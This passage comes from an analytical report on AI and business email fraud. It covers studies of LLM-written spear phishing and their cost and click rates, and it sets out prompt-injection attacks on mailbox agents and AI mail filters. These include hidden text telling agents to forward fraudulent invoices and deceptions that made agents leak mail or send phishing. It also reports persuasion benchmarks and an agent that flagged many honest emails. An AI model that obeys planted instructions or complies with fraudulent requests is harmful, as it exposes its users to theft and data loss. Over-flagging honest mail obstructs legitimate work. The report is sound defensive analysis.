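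### The 2024 benchmark

The best-known figures come from an experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people on and around university campuses, offered each a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Each person received one of four kinds of message.

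| Message | Click rate | Human time per message |
|---|---|---|
| Existing spam, reworked | 12% | 15 minutes |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 30 minutes |
| Researched, written and sent by AI | 54% | 1 minute |
| The same, with a person checking | 56% | 4 minutes 24 seconds |

Each group had about 25 people, so these percentages come from 3 clicks in the first group and 13 or 14 in each of the others. That is enough data to show that the other messages drew more clicks than the spam, but far too little to show that AI matched the experts, because their true click rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points in either direction.

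The comparison with experts was also uneven. The experts wrote one message for everyone in their group, about research jobs open to students from any field, while the AI searched the web for each person and wrote to them individually. So the AI needed individual research to match one good email sent to a whole group. Heiding and colleagues expect the experts' approach to work less well on a more varied audience, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

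The AI's profiles of its targets were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Participants had made the profiling easier by giving their university and field when they signed up.

In an earlier experiment with the same lead author, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), AI did much worse than an expert method. Among the 112 participants, 30% to 44% clicked on messages written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for messages that followed the expert method. AI seems to have improved a lot in about a year, though both experiments were small and used different messages. The journal version of the newer study, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates, so its results are still for 2024 models.

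### When the AI pays for itself

Heiding and colleagues also estimated how many people a criminal would have to target before an AI system became worth building. Their calculation resembles the return formula but splits the success rate into the chance of a click and the chance that a click leads to money.

The researchers had no credible data on the second probability, so they used marketing conversion rates, which measure the share of visitors who become customers. They took a low rate of 0.6% (real estate), a middle rate of 2.35% (the median) and a high rate of 7.9% (food and drink). They assumed that each success brings in $136, an industry estimate for phishing in general. An AI message costs five cents and takes a minute of the criminal's time. Building the system takes 260 hours, or $16,120 at $62 an hour. The researchers spent roughly that many hours themselves, working five hours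 a week for a year, and AI coding tools have probably reduced the time since.

On these assumptions, and with the criminal's time valued at Russian wages, they concluded that AI beats human experts for groups of around 5,000 targets at any of the three rates. Their own inputs give a slightly higher number. AI saves about $2.60 a message, nearly all of it the value of the expert's half-hour, so it takes about 6,200 messages to recover $16,120. At American wages, it would take fewer than 1,000 because the expert's time is worth much more.

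In most of these scenarios the experts would earn more in an ordinary job, so the AI system can beat them and still earn the criminal less than a job would. To earn more than an ordinary job pays, a criminal using the AI system needs 2,859 targets at the high rate, 10,213 at the middle rate and 54,123 at the low rate.

These thresholds don't apply to payment diversion. The mean BEC loss reported to the FBI in 2025 was about 900 times $136, so one average theft would repay the development cost several times over. The 260 hours therefore hardly matter, and profit depends almost entirely on how often an attempt succeeds.

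### Where "50 times more profitable" comes from

Heiding and colleagues wrote that AI can increase the profitability of phishing by up to 50 times. Microsoft (2025) repeated the claim to a much larger audience in its annual *Digital Defense Report*, alongside click rates of 54% for AI phishing and 12% for "standard" attempts. All three numbers match the 2024 experiment, so they almost certainly came from it.

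The researchers don't show how they got 50, and only one pair of their results gives a ratio close to it. With the high marketing rate and Russian wages, AI earns $338.60 an hour and human experts earn $6.10, a ratio of about 55. These figures leave out the cost of building the system and the time it takes to turn a click into money. In all the other scenarios, the experts earn less than they would in an ordinary job, so they have no profit to compare with the AI's.

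Most of the ratio comes from speed. The calculation assumes 60 messages an hour from AI and two from an expert, so the profit per message is $5.64 for AI and $3.05 for the expert. A criminal would need an endless supply of equally good targets to get the full benefit. With a list of 200 finance managers, using AI instead of an expert would less than double the profit, even on the assumptions most favourable to AI.

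The headline of PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* compares AI phishing attempts with "human ones", but the 12% baseline came from reworked spam. The messages that human experts wrote did as well as the AI's.

### A test on 7,741 university employees

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test as part of security training at TU Braunschweig, a German university. Their system searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. Most of those 4,010 received a personal message written by AI. Nearly everyone else got one of two generic messages, one written by AI and one by a person. A senior researcher also wrote 100 personal messages by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

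| Message | Sent | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by AI | 3,310 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised, by a person | 100 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The first rate is a share of messages sent, and the others are shares of messages delivered. On the same basis as the others, it would be 10.4%.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but their data suggest a smaller effect. Everyone who got a personalised message had a public profile, while most people who got a generic one did not, and the two groups may differ in other ways. To allow for this, the researchers also sent generic messages to about 600 people who did have profiles. Roughly 6% of them clicked, so among comparable people, personalisation raised the click rate by about 70%, which is still a large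 gain for a few cents.

The human researcher did more than twice as well as the AI, which seems to contradict the 2024 result. The likely reasons are that this time the person tailored each message and the AI was weaker. Czybik and colleagues used small open models on their own hardware, both for privacy and to imitate a criminal who avoids commercial services. In a small side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets. A criminal with a current commercial model would probably narrow the gap, but the experiment can't show by how much.

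The third of recipients with the most public information in their profiles clicked least often, at 6.3%, compared with more than 12% in each of the other two thirds. When the AI had a lot of material, it tended to paraphrase and drift from the facts that would have made the message feel personal. People with a large public presence may also be warier.

The employees knew that a phishing test was coming, and the university had run such tests before. Both facts probably lowered the click rates. But the researchers had the messages bypass the spam filter, which raised the number that people saw, though perhaps only slightly, since the university's filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 messages in a separate check.

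The comparison between AI-written and human-written phishing changes when the message comes from a colleague's hijacked account. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested such messages on roughly 9,000 employees of a large American public university. According to Czybik and colleagues, the AI-written messages could match those written by people.

### What personal details add

Braunschweig's system used only information it could find on the web. A criminal who has got into a mailbox, or has deceived an agent with access to one, could also learn who works with whom and on what. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) give some idea of what those details would add. They asked 180 American workers about their jobs, had GPT-4o write eight phishing emails to each of them, and asked the workers what they would do with each email. The participants knew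 the emails were fake.

Participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases when the AI had only the person's workplace, and in 43.0% when it also had their name, job title, duties, a colleague's name and a shared project. These are stated intentions in a survey, so the increase is more informative than either percentage.

Personal details helped only when they fit the recipient. About a third of participants' comments about these details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant rejected a message that mentioned lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans". Participants were also suspicious of requests that would normally reach them some other way, such as by phone or in a chat program. An outsider would struggle to learn these habits, but an attacker who can read someone's mail could easily see them.

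Personal details also made people less likely to report the emails. When people did not choose the link, the share of responses reporting the email as phishing fell from 37% to 28%, and the share simply deleting it rose. If people behaved the same way at work, a firm would get fewer warnings about its most carefully targeted attacks.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five language models use public Instagram posts to write nearly 18,000 emails aimed at 200 account holders. They sent none of the emails. Some of their 70 paid raters judged a sample and gave it an average suspicion score of 2.75 out of 5. The other raters gave real phishing emails an average of 4.44.

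The gap probably overstates the AI's advantage, because the real phishing emails came from a database of reported phishing, so somebody had already spotted them. More interestingly, raters found the AI's emails no more suspicious than ordinary office mail, which they scored at 3.11. But the raters were strangers to the account holders and couldn't tell whether the personal details were true, so the scores are weak evidence of how the targets would have reacted.

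### A few cents per message

Estimates of the cost of a personalised AI message have fallen since 2023, though they don't all cover the same things.

- *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) put fully automated spear phishing at 34 cents a message, compared with 25 cents for ordinary phishing with AI.
- Heiding and colleagues spent about four cents a message on AI in 2024 and allowed another cent for sending it.
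- Czybik and colleagues estimated $120 for 4,010 messages, or three cents each, including web searches and a rented processor.
- Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues put the cost at $0.002 to $0.004, but only for generating the text. Even that looks too low for their most expensive model, GPT-4. The prices they quote and the average amount of text they report give about 1.2 cents.

The differences hardly matter to a criminal hoping for thousands of dollars. The cost of human labour is a more useful comparison. The seven minutes of work in the Braunschweig experiment would cost about 64 cents at the Russian wage used by Heiding and colleagues, and about $4 at their American wage. Once the different click rates are included, each click costs about 30 cents with AI and between $2.60 and $17 with a human writer.

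AI is therefore much cheaper for collecting clicks from a large group, but a human writer can still be the better choice for a short list. At the Braunschweig rates, 100 well-chosen targets would give a human writer 24 clicks and AI 10. The 14 extra clicks would cost at most about $400, which is very little if any of them could lead to a six-figure payment.

The cost of a few cents also covers only the first message. In payment diversion, somebody may have to answer the clerk's questions, and the criminal needs a bank account to receive the money. AI can help with the replies, but none of these estimates includes the cost of writing them.

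### Click rates among ordinary employees

The 54% from 2024 is far above what employers see in practice. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health through ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months and found that training offered limited value. The study gives a good picture of a large workforce, though it didn't test AI.

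According to SC Media UK's *Research: Awareness Training Shows Common Failures*, 56% of the employees clicked at least once, more than a quarter at least twice and nearly 10% three or more times. If everyone received all ten messages, the average click rate was at least 9% per message. ATD, an association for workplace trainers, points out that the subject of the message made a big difference.

In another workplace study, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), at least 35.5% of employees fell for a simulated message at some point during a year, but the rate in the final quarter averaged 4.2%. The paper credits training with a 52% reduction in susceptibility, which is hard to reconcile with the San Diego results. Training programmes, workforces and the difficulty of the test messages differ between studies.

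So the personalised AI messages in Braunschweig did about as well as the average test message in San Diego. The two workforces aren't directly comparable, but the similar results are a reason not to treat any click rate as a fixed property of AI. Who receives the message, what it is about and whether they expect a test can matter as much as who wrote it. The volunteers in the 2024 experiment had agreed to receive emails tailored to their interests, and many students hope to be offered a research opportunity.

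### Why a click is not a payment

Clicking on a link takes a second, and almost anyone with a mailbox can do it. A payment needs someone with the authority to make it, who must keep believing the request while entering the details, and often a second person to approve it. Either of them may call the supplier at any point to check the request. Most of the people in these experiments were students or university staff, who presumably couldn't have paid a company's invoice.

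Many BEC messages don't contain a link. The false Norrvik invoice only had to get a clerk to update a bank account number. Click rates are more relevant to account takeover, but the victim still has to enter a password after clicking.

The marketing rates that Heiding and colleagues borrowed illustrate how poorly clicks predict payments. If 54% of recipients click and 7.9% of those clicks lead to money, about one message in 23 succeeds. If 10% click and 0.6% of those clicks lead to money, about one in 1,700 does. These estimates of p, the chance that an attempt leads to a payment, differ by a factor of seventy, and both depend on how people respond to legitimate businesses. Experiments with AI-written messages have measured the cost of an attempt far more precisely than its chance of success.

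### How much BEC mail is AI-written

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, estimated that AI had written at least about 14% of BEC messages and 51% of spam by April 2025. The team, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security firm Barracuda, used hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected.

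Nobody can be certain whether a person or a chatbot wrote a given email. For Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), researchers therefore calibrated three detection methods on AI emails of their own and on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. Their collection went back to February 2022. All three methods showed AI use rising steadily after ChatGPT appeared. The figures of 14% and 51% come from the most precise method.

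This is a sensible method, and the older emails show how often a detector mistakes human writing for AI. The estimate is cautious for messages like those in the sample. It excludes messages that Barracuda failed to catch, so if AI helps BEC messages escape detection, the true share is higher. The estimate could also be too high, because people who read a lot of chatbot text may have started to write like a chatbot.

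Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to improve their emails, for example by removing typos, and not to change their strategies. The team also found signs that attackers use AI to produce several versions of the same message.

In the FBI's figures, only about half a percent of BEC complaints in 2025 were labelled as AI-related. The Columbia estimate of 14% is more than 25 times higher. The two needn't match, because the Columbia figure is a share of messages and the FBI's is a share of complaints, but a gap this large fits the suspicion that victims seldom know whether AI wrote the email. The Columbia estimate is for April 2025, when AI use was still rising, so the share is probably higher now.

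### A million requests for $50,000

In September 2026, Microsoft reported that it had detected more than a million emails from one BEC campaign between 3 and 5 August. Nearly 88% went to users in the United States. The criminals posed as chief executives and other senior managers, and asked accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000 for a ServiceNow business software subscription. The emails included a forged ServiceNow invoice and an invented exchange between executives at ServiceNow and the target company. Microsoft found no evidence of a break-in at ServiceNow.

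Microsoft inferred the use of AI mostly from the code that controls the emails' layout. It contained long explanatory comments and neatly labelled sections, which are common in code that chatbots produce. Microsoft acknowledged that these signs don't show how much of the content AI generated. Someone could have used a chatbot for the layout and written the message without one. The tailoring was also simple enough for ordinary mail-merge software to do. The story stayed much the same across emails, while details such as the names of the company and its executive changed.

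Microsoft, which sells email security, did not report whether any recipients paid or lost money, so the success rate is unknown. A low rate would have been enough to cover the cost. Researching and writing each message individually cost three cents in Braunschweig. At that price, a million emails would cost about $30,000, less than a single payment of $50,000. Filling in a template costs even less, and was already cheap before chatbots.

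## Agents misled by instructions planted in incoming mail

The ServiceNow campaign that Microsoft detected in August 2026 could only work if someone in an accounts department read the request and believed it. Some criminals now also write for the software that reads such people's mail. They use prompt injection, and the argument that this endangers anyone with a mailbox agent is short:

1. An agent reads its user's orders and strangers' mail as one stream of text.
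2. Nothing in the agent reliably separates the two.
3. The agent has permission to act in its user's accounts.
4. Therefore, a stranger who can send mail can sometimes act with the user's permissions.

A single success would prove that instructions planted in incoming mail sometimes mislead agents. A criminal, or a firm deciding whether to let an agent read its mail, needs to know how often this happens.

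### One stream of text

The claim about a single stream is the least controversial because it describes how developers build these agents. A stranger can influence the agent only after it fetches a message, which puts the stranger's words in the same input as the user's.

Instructions can also be planted in documents other than mail. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. If one applicant's CV contains an instruction to approve the candidate, the model may follow it, even though the recruiter supplied the CV only for assessment.

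### The case that the flaw is inherent

Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy in ordinary software, but David C argues that they can't fix a language model the same way. He calls such models "inherently confusable". Researchers are trying to train models to prioritize real instructions over text that resembles them, to mark outside content as data, and to detect planted instructions. In his view, these methods all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He has least faith in lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a command endlessly.

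He therefore wants firms to treat prompt injection as a permanent risk and to keep language models out of jobs where the remaining risk is unacceptable. He also warns against any product that claims to stop the attack. Sublime Security, which sells protection against it, likewise writes in *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* that there is currently no complete technical solution.

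The argument convincingly shows that agents can't be guaranteed to ignore planted instructions, but it doesn't show that they often follow them. A human clerk also has no built-in barrier between her manager's orders and a stranger's letter, yet she rarely confuses the two.

The lack of a guarantee still matters because attackers can easily send so many emails. The standard fix for SQL injection works however many times an attacker tries. A model that resists 99.9% of planted instructions would still obey about a thousand if an agent read every email in a campaign of a million. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites came to depend on databases without protecting them, and better habits took hold only after a decade of break-ins. David C fears that firms will repeat this with AI, which has no equivalent fix.

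### The developers' reply

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Developers can instead show a falling attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Anthropic publishes these rates in its system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, come from VentureBeat, and the later ones come from The Decoder.

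| Claude model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Writing code | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | The same Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.8% |
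| Mythos 5 | The same Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 scenarios in which it used a web browser. This is a strong result, but the model could still fail in 2% or 3% of similar scenarios.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external test of planted instructions. If that is the Gray Swan test in the same form, Mythos 5.1's rate is below 2.0%. Anthropic has since released another version, which Mowshowitz reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

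The Gray Swan results are good evidence of improvement, because the test stayed the same while the models changed. The Opus 4.6 results show why no single rate should be treated as a property of a model, since it scored 0% or 78.6% depending on what it was doing.

A success rate for single attempts can also mislead. If each attempt on the screen-operating agent had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attackers would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. They needed 200, so some situations must have been much easier to exploit than others. An agent with a low average rate may still be fooled nearly every time in a minority of situations.

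### A test on 63 mail applications

None of Anthropic's figures above is for an agent running a mailbox, but Wu and colleagues tested such agents. Their four standard attacks, which put an open command in the email, succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13% of attempts. More elaborate versions, including some that software had refined in advance, succeeded in 5% to 33%.

The researchers' own attack, designed for mail, gives the agent a false impression of the mailbox's condition. It succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (73.54%). Models usually ignore an open command because it reveals its purpose and conflicts with the user's request, a conflict that a false belief about the mailbox doesn't create. When the researchers removed the false impression but kept the rest of the message, the success rate fell to 23%.

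The 480 trials covered six models, four software frameworks and four goals. Two of those goals matter most for payment diversion. The attack got the agent to give its user false information in 79% of trials and to send phishing mail from the user's account in 68%. It succeeded most often against DeepSeek-V3.2, at 85%, and least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 57.5%.

The models' own judgement stopped only about 13% of all the attacks. In 64 of the 127 failed attacks, the model doubted the false condition, rejected the action that was supposed to follow from it, or refused outright. In 12 more, the agent asked for confirmation or further authority. The other 51 failed for reasons such as a bungled step, a missing permission or a software error.

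Wu and colleagues then tried the attack on 63 finished applications that connect a language model to a working mailbox. They used test accounts and invented confidential mail, and counted an application as hijacked if it disclosed that mail to them. All 63 applications disclosed the mail with each of the six models. Attacks also worked on ten email services.

The "all 63" result isn't directly comparable with the 73.54% rate because the researchers could try again after a failure. They needed 696 attempts for 378 combinations of application and model, so about 54% of attempts succeeded. In the controlled trials, the rate for disclosing private mail was 77%. Finished applications seem to have resisted somewhat better than the bare frameworks, though the difference matters little if a second email costs a few cents.

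The applications came from a search of GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models. The sample probably leans towards open-source projects and may not represent well the assistants that large mail providers build into their products.

The researchers reported the flaws to the 67 vendors that make the 63 applications and four frameworks. Twenty-two vendors, including all four framework makers, acknowledged the risk. The reports led to 16 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The researchers withheld the catalogue numbers because the flaws were still unfixed when the paper appeared.

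### Why 2% and 73% can both be right

The gap between the 73.54% and Opus 5's 2.0% doesn't support the conclusion that the newest models have nearly solved the problem, or that the developers' tests are too easy.

The tests differ in the model, the task, the number of attempts, the safeguards in place and what counts as success. The largest difference may be the attack itself. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the success rate rose from 4.58% with standard attacks to 73.54% when only the content of the email changed and the models, frameworks and goals stayed the same. The results for the standard attacks alone would have made mailbox agents look fairly safe.

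The same could be true of any low figure from a developer, because it measures how the model handled the attacks that the testers tried, and a new kind of attack may do much better. But the six models in the mailbox experiment are not the current ones. Anthropic has replaced Sonnet 4.6, and the later Claude models may well resist the mail-specific attack better than 57.5% suggests, though someone would have to run that attack on them to find out.

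### What permissions and checks change

A firm can limit what an agent may do, even though it can't change how the language model processes text. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the agent has, and to ask what the worst result would be. He puts more trust in ordinary software that limits the agent's actions, whatever the model outputs, than in attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. He cites early design work of this kind from Google and ETH Zurich.

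The mailbox experiment gives his advice good support. Wu and colleagues repeated their attack against several defences:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.5% |
| General warnings to the model, or marks around outside text | 71% to 73% |
| A second model that looks for planted instructions | 70% to 71% |
| An instruction to distrust unsupported claims about the mailbox | 61% |
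| A check on whether the agent's actions still serve the user's task | 37.5% |
| Limits on which tools the agent may use for each task | 26.7% |
| A check of the mailbox's real condition, and of whether the action fits the task | 0% |

Defences that relied on a model to recognise the deception barely helped. Limiting the agent's tools stopped nearly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, even though the planted instructions presumably misled the model as much as before.

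Checking the mailbox's actual state blocked all 480 attempts. Before the agent acts on a claim about the mailbox, the software verifies the claim with the mail service. If the claim is true, the software then checks whether the proposed action and its recipient make sense for the task. The researchers designed this defence against their own attack, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. An attacker who knew about the check would presumably base the deception on something else.

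The check can also only confirm facts that the mail service holds, and no mail service knows whether Norrvik has changed banks.

Requiring a person to approve each risky action would also block some attacks, but Wu and colleagues point out that it interrupts the automation people wanted. An agent could still mislead the person approving its actions. The 79% success rate for false information is a reason to be careful even with agents that can only read and summarise.

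### EchoLeak and the October campaigns

Commercial software was also vulnerable. In 2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's AI assistant for its 365 office software. Instructions planted in an email could make the assistant send internal data to an outsider. Hive Security classes the flaw as "zero-click", meaning that the victim did not have to open a link or an attachment. Microsoft has since fixed it. EchoLeak showed that a stranger could use email to exploit a widely sold assistant's permissions against its user, although the flaw exposed confidential data and did not involve payments.

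By October 2026, criminals had tried something closer to payment diversion. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that the email security firm Sublime Security observed on 22 October. The emails went mainly to financial controllers and appeared to come from a co-founder or chief executive of their own company. They included an invoice for about $88,000, supposedly from a cybersecurity firm, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. They also included an invented earlier exchange to make the request look like part of a conversation.

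Up to this point the attack was ordinary BEC, much like the ServiceNow campaign. But the emails also contained a request, hidden from human readers, for an agent to forward the message and its invoice to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company.

A controller might well have an agent forward invoices to accounts, and the request did not involve paying anyone or sending secrets outside the firm. If it had worked, the accounts staff would have received the invoice from their own financial controller. The agent would have been deceived and then used to deceive the staff, as in the example of the purchasing manager at Hallam & Reed.

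Sublime Security tried the message on several models. Some didn't mention the hidden text, some included it in their summary of the email, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent doesn't say how many models responded in each way or mention any that forwarded the message, and it is unclear whether the tested models could forward mail.

These reactions suggest that planting text carries a risk for the criminal. The criminal loses nothing if the model ignores the text, because the controller may still believe the visible invoice. But if the model repeats the text in a summary or recommends reporting the email, that may alert a controller who would otherwise have paid. Mail filters can also look for the concealed text, which Sublime Security used as one of the signals for detecting the campaign.

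Another campaign from the same month required only that the agent be able to read email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda analysed a phishing email made to look like internal correspondence, with an attachment that would lead to stolen passwords or malicious software. If the recipient overlooked the email, text planted in it could make an AI assistant present it as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox.

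Barracuda also described an invoice email with planted text instructing the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. The method is the same as in the Norrvik fraud, except that the assistant takes the place of the bookkeeper's note. An employee who would question a stranger's email might act on the same request in a to-do list written by the assistant. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

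Neither account reports a loss through an agent, or a confirmed case of an agent obeying the planted text outside a test. This is only slight reassurance, because security companies study the emails they catch and often can't see what happened to those they missed. A victim might not know either. If an agent had forwarded the $88,000 invoice and a clerk had paid it, the company's records would show a message from the controller to accounts, and the complaint to the FBI would look like any other BEC case.

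### Planted text for mail filters

Most of the planted text in real emails seems to be aimed at AI security filters rather than agents. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, wrote in June that almost all the prompt injection Sublime Security was seeing tried to make AI security tools judge an email harmless. Once such an email gets past the filter, the fraud still depends on deceiving a person.

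It is unclear how well planted instructions work. Sublime Security says it depends on how suspicious the rest of the email is, and gives an example its own filter caught because of other warning signs. A source named Wescott told IT Brew he had seen a few dozen such emails in one week. "We did not see it work," he said, though he could imagine cases where it would.

Criminals have good reason to target mail filters rather than agents. Nearly every business mailbox has a filter, while agents that can forward invoices are still new to many firms. A message that gets past the filter can also earn money through ordinary deception, so the criminal doesn't have to guess which software the victim uses or what it is allowed to do. If this explains their preference, attacks on agents should become more common as more firms connect agents to their mail. The October campaigns fit that prediction, but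 two examples are too few to establish a trend.

Counts of these attacks need careful reading, partly because sources define the same terms differently. The British NCSC uses "indirect" prompt injection for any instruction planted in content that an AI system later processes. Sublime Security uses "indirect" for attacks on filters and "direct" for attacks on agents, so the October invoice fraud is direct by its definition but indirect by the NCSC's.

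Microsoft (2026) described a large phishing campaign that used a concealment method known from prompt injection research. The criminals used it to stop filters from recognising words typical of financial scams, and the emails contained no concealed instructions to an AI system. Anyone counting attacks on AI by looking for this method would have wrongly included these emails.

### From an obedient agent to a payment

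An attack success rate is only one part of p, the chance that an attempt leads to a payment. For a fraud that works through an agent, p is the product of three probabilities:

p = g × h × q

Here g is the chance that an agent with the necessary permissions reads the email, h is the attack success rate, and q is the chance that the agent's action ends in a payment. The experiments measure only h, which ranges from about 2% in the Gray Swan test of Opus 5 to 73.54% in the mailbox trials.

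Suppose, with made-up figures, that one email in a hundred reaches a suitable agent, one obedient agent in ten leads to a payment, and each theft leaves the criminal with $60,000. The average email would then earn $60 multiplied by the share of suitable agents that obey. That is about $44 at the mailbox trials' success rate and $1.20 at a rate of 2%. Even if only one agent in a thousand obeyed, the average would be six cents, twice what it cost to research and write a personal message in the Braunschweig experiment.

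A criminal who was going to send the email anyway would pay even less, because adding the planted text costs almost nothing. The main deterrent would be the risk that the text alerts a filter or the recipient. Better models reduce h, but firms determine g when they connect agents to their mail. If ten times as many mailboxes had an agent with the necessary permissions, each of these averages would rise tenfold even if the attack did not improve.

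## Agents persuaded by ordinary dishonest requests

A developer can tell an agent never to obey commands in a stranger's email, but a persuasion attack contains only a dishonest request. The developer can't tell the agent to ignore every request, because most of an assistant's work with email is handling requests.

### Two identical messages

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, show why the usual advice against prompt injection, to treat email as data and take instructions only from the user, isn't enough. In their example, someone emails a request for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The claim of approval is already data, so the advice doesn't help the agent determine whether it is true.

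Suppose Hallam & Reed's agent receives a message from the real email account of Norrvik's bookkeeper, saying that the mill has changed banks. The message may be true, or a thief may have sent the same words from the bookkeeper's account. The agent has never seen the new bank account number in either case and can't tell the two apart from the text, so it will treat the thief exactly as it treats the mill.

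Probability theory puts this more precisely:

odds of fraud after reading = odds of fraud before reading × L

Here L is how many times more likely a thief is to send this message than the real supplier is. A clumsy forgery has a high L, and a good model will notice it. A perfect imitation has an L of 1, so reading it doesn't change the estimated chance of fraud. If one in fifty such announcements is fraudulent, the agent can accept all fifty and pay one thief, or refuse them all and turn away 49 honest suppliers. A more intelligent model would face the same choice. To identify the fraud, it needs a fact from outside the message, such as the bookkeeper's answer when someone calls the number on file.

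This argument limits what agents can achieve by reading, but it doesn't show how often they fail, because most criminals don't manage a perfect imitation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a similar argument, which they call informal, that any fixed rule will either let some false claims through or block some true ones.

They also tested whether defences against planted instructions help. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that were identical except for one clause, which in one version claimed an authority the user had never given. Two filters built to catch prompt injection did little better than chance at telling the versions apart. A Llama model trained to resist injection did worse than the ordinary version. When the user had asked only for a summary, it sent a reply to more than 85% of the emails, while the ordinary version replied to about half. These are older open models, but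 the result suggests that an agent that resists planted commands may not resist a plausible lie.

### Emails adapted to the agent

Tan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published AgentPhishing in October 2026. Each agent was told to manage an inbox and chose what to do with one email at a time. The researchers counted a phishing email as detected if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed. They counted the agent as complying if it chose to click a link or provide information, or drafted an unsafe reply.

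Six agents first received phishing emails from public collections, several of which date from 2005 to 2008. They detected every one and complied with none. This is weak evidence of safety, since the models may well have seen these collections in training. The researchers then had software repeatedly adjust how it wrote emails according to each agent's responses. The results for emails adapted to each agent were very different:

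| Agent | Phishing emails detected | Requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 17% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17% | 58% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0% | 83% |

The percentages come from only 11 or 12 phishing emails per agent, so GPT-5.4's 9% compliance rate represents a single email. It failed to detect six of the 11 but complied with only one, so an agent can miss a fraud and still not do what the criminal wants. Sonnet 5 also detected every email adapted to the other five agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash was less consistent, complying with 18% of the emails adapted to Qwen.

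Tan and colleagues then tested nine more agents, using both the adapted emails and emails from a general version of the method. Against the general version, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max detected under 10% of the phishing emails and complied with over 45%. The other five agents, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each missed at most one of the 11 emails. Of these five, only Haiku complied with a request, and it did so once.

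Several of the agents that failed are small, cheap models. A firm that wants an agent to read thousands of emails a day has reason to choose one of these to keep costs down.

Some of the resistant agents also reported honest emails as phishing. Over all seven batches of emails, GPT-5.6 detected all 82 phishing emails but also reported 20 of the 58 honest ones. Haiku 4.5 reported only two honest emails but complied with six dishonest requests. A firm can't tell from the detection rate alone how much honest business an agent would obstruct.

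AgentPhishing scored the actions that agents chose and the replies they drafted, but didn't carry them out. Paying an invoice wasn't among the possible actions. The compliance rate therefore estimates h, the attack success rate, for requests to click or disclose something. It doesn't measure how often a payment would follow. Each attack was a single message, while a real criminal can answer the agent's questions.

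### Attackers who keep talking

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in longer conversations. The team, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, wrote 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. In each task, an agent manages a simulated person's accounts while GPT-5.4, playing a con artist, tries to talk it into sending money or revealing confidential information. The attacker can only send messages, but the agent can also call the person's contacts, search the web and make transfers. An attack succeeds if the software logs an unauthorised transfer or a leak, so the benchmark measures what agents did, though with simulated money.

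All 11 models failed some tasks. Success rates ranged from 16.9% to 84.3% in Chinese, and from 38.8% to 94.4% for the ten models tested in English. The table shows some of the results, including two for models given a safety prompt, which adds five rules about checking requests.

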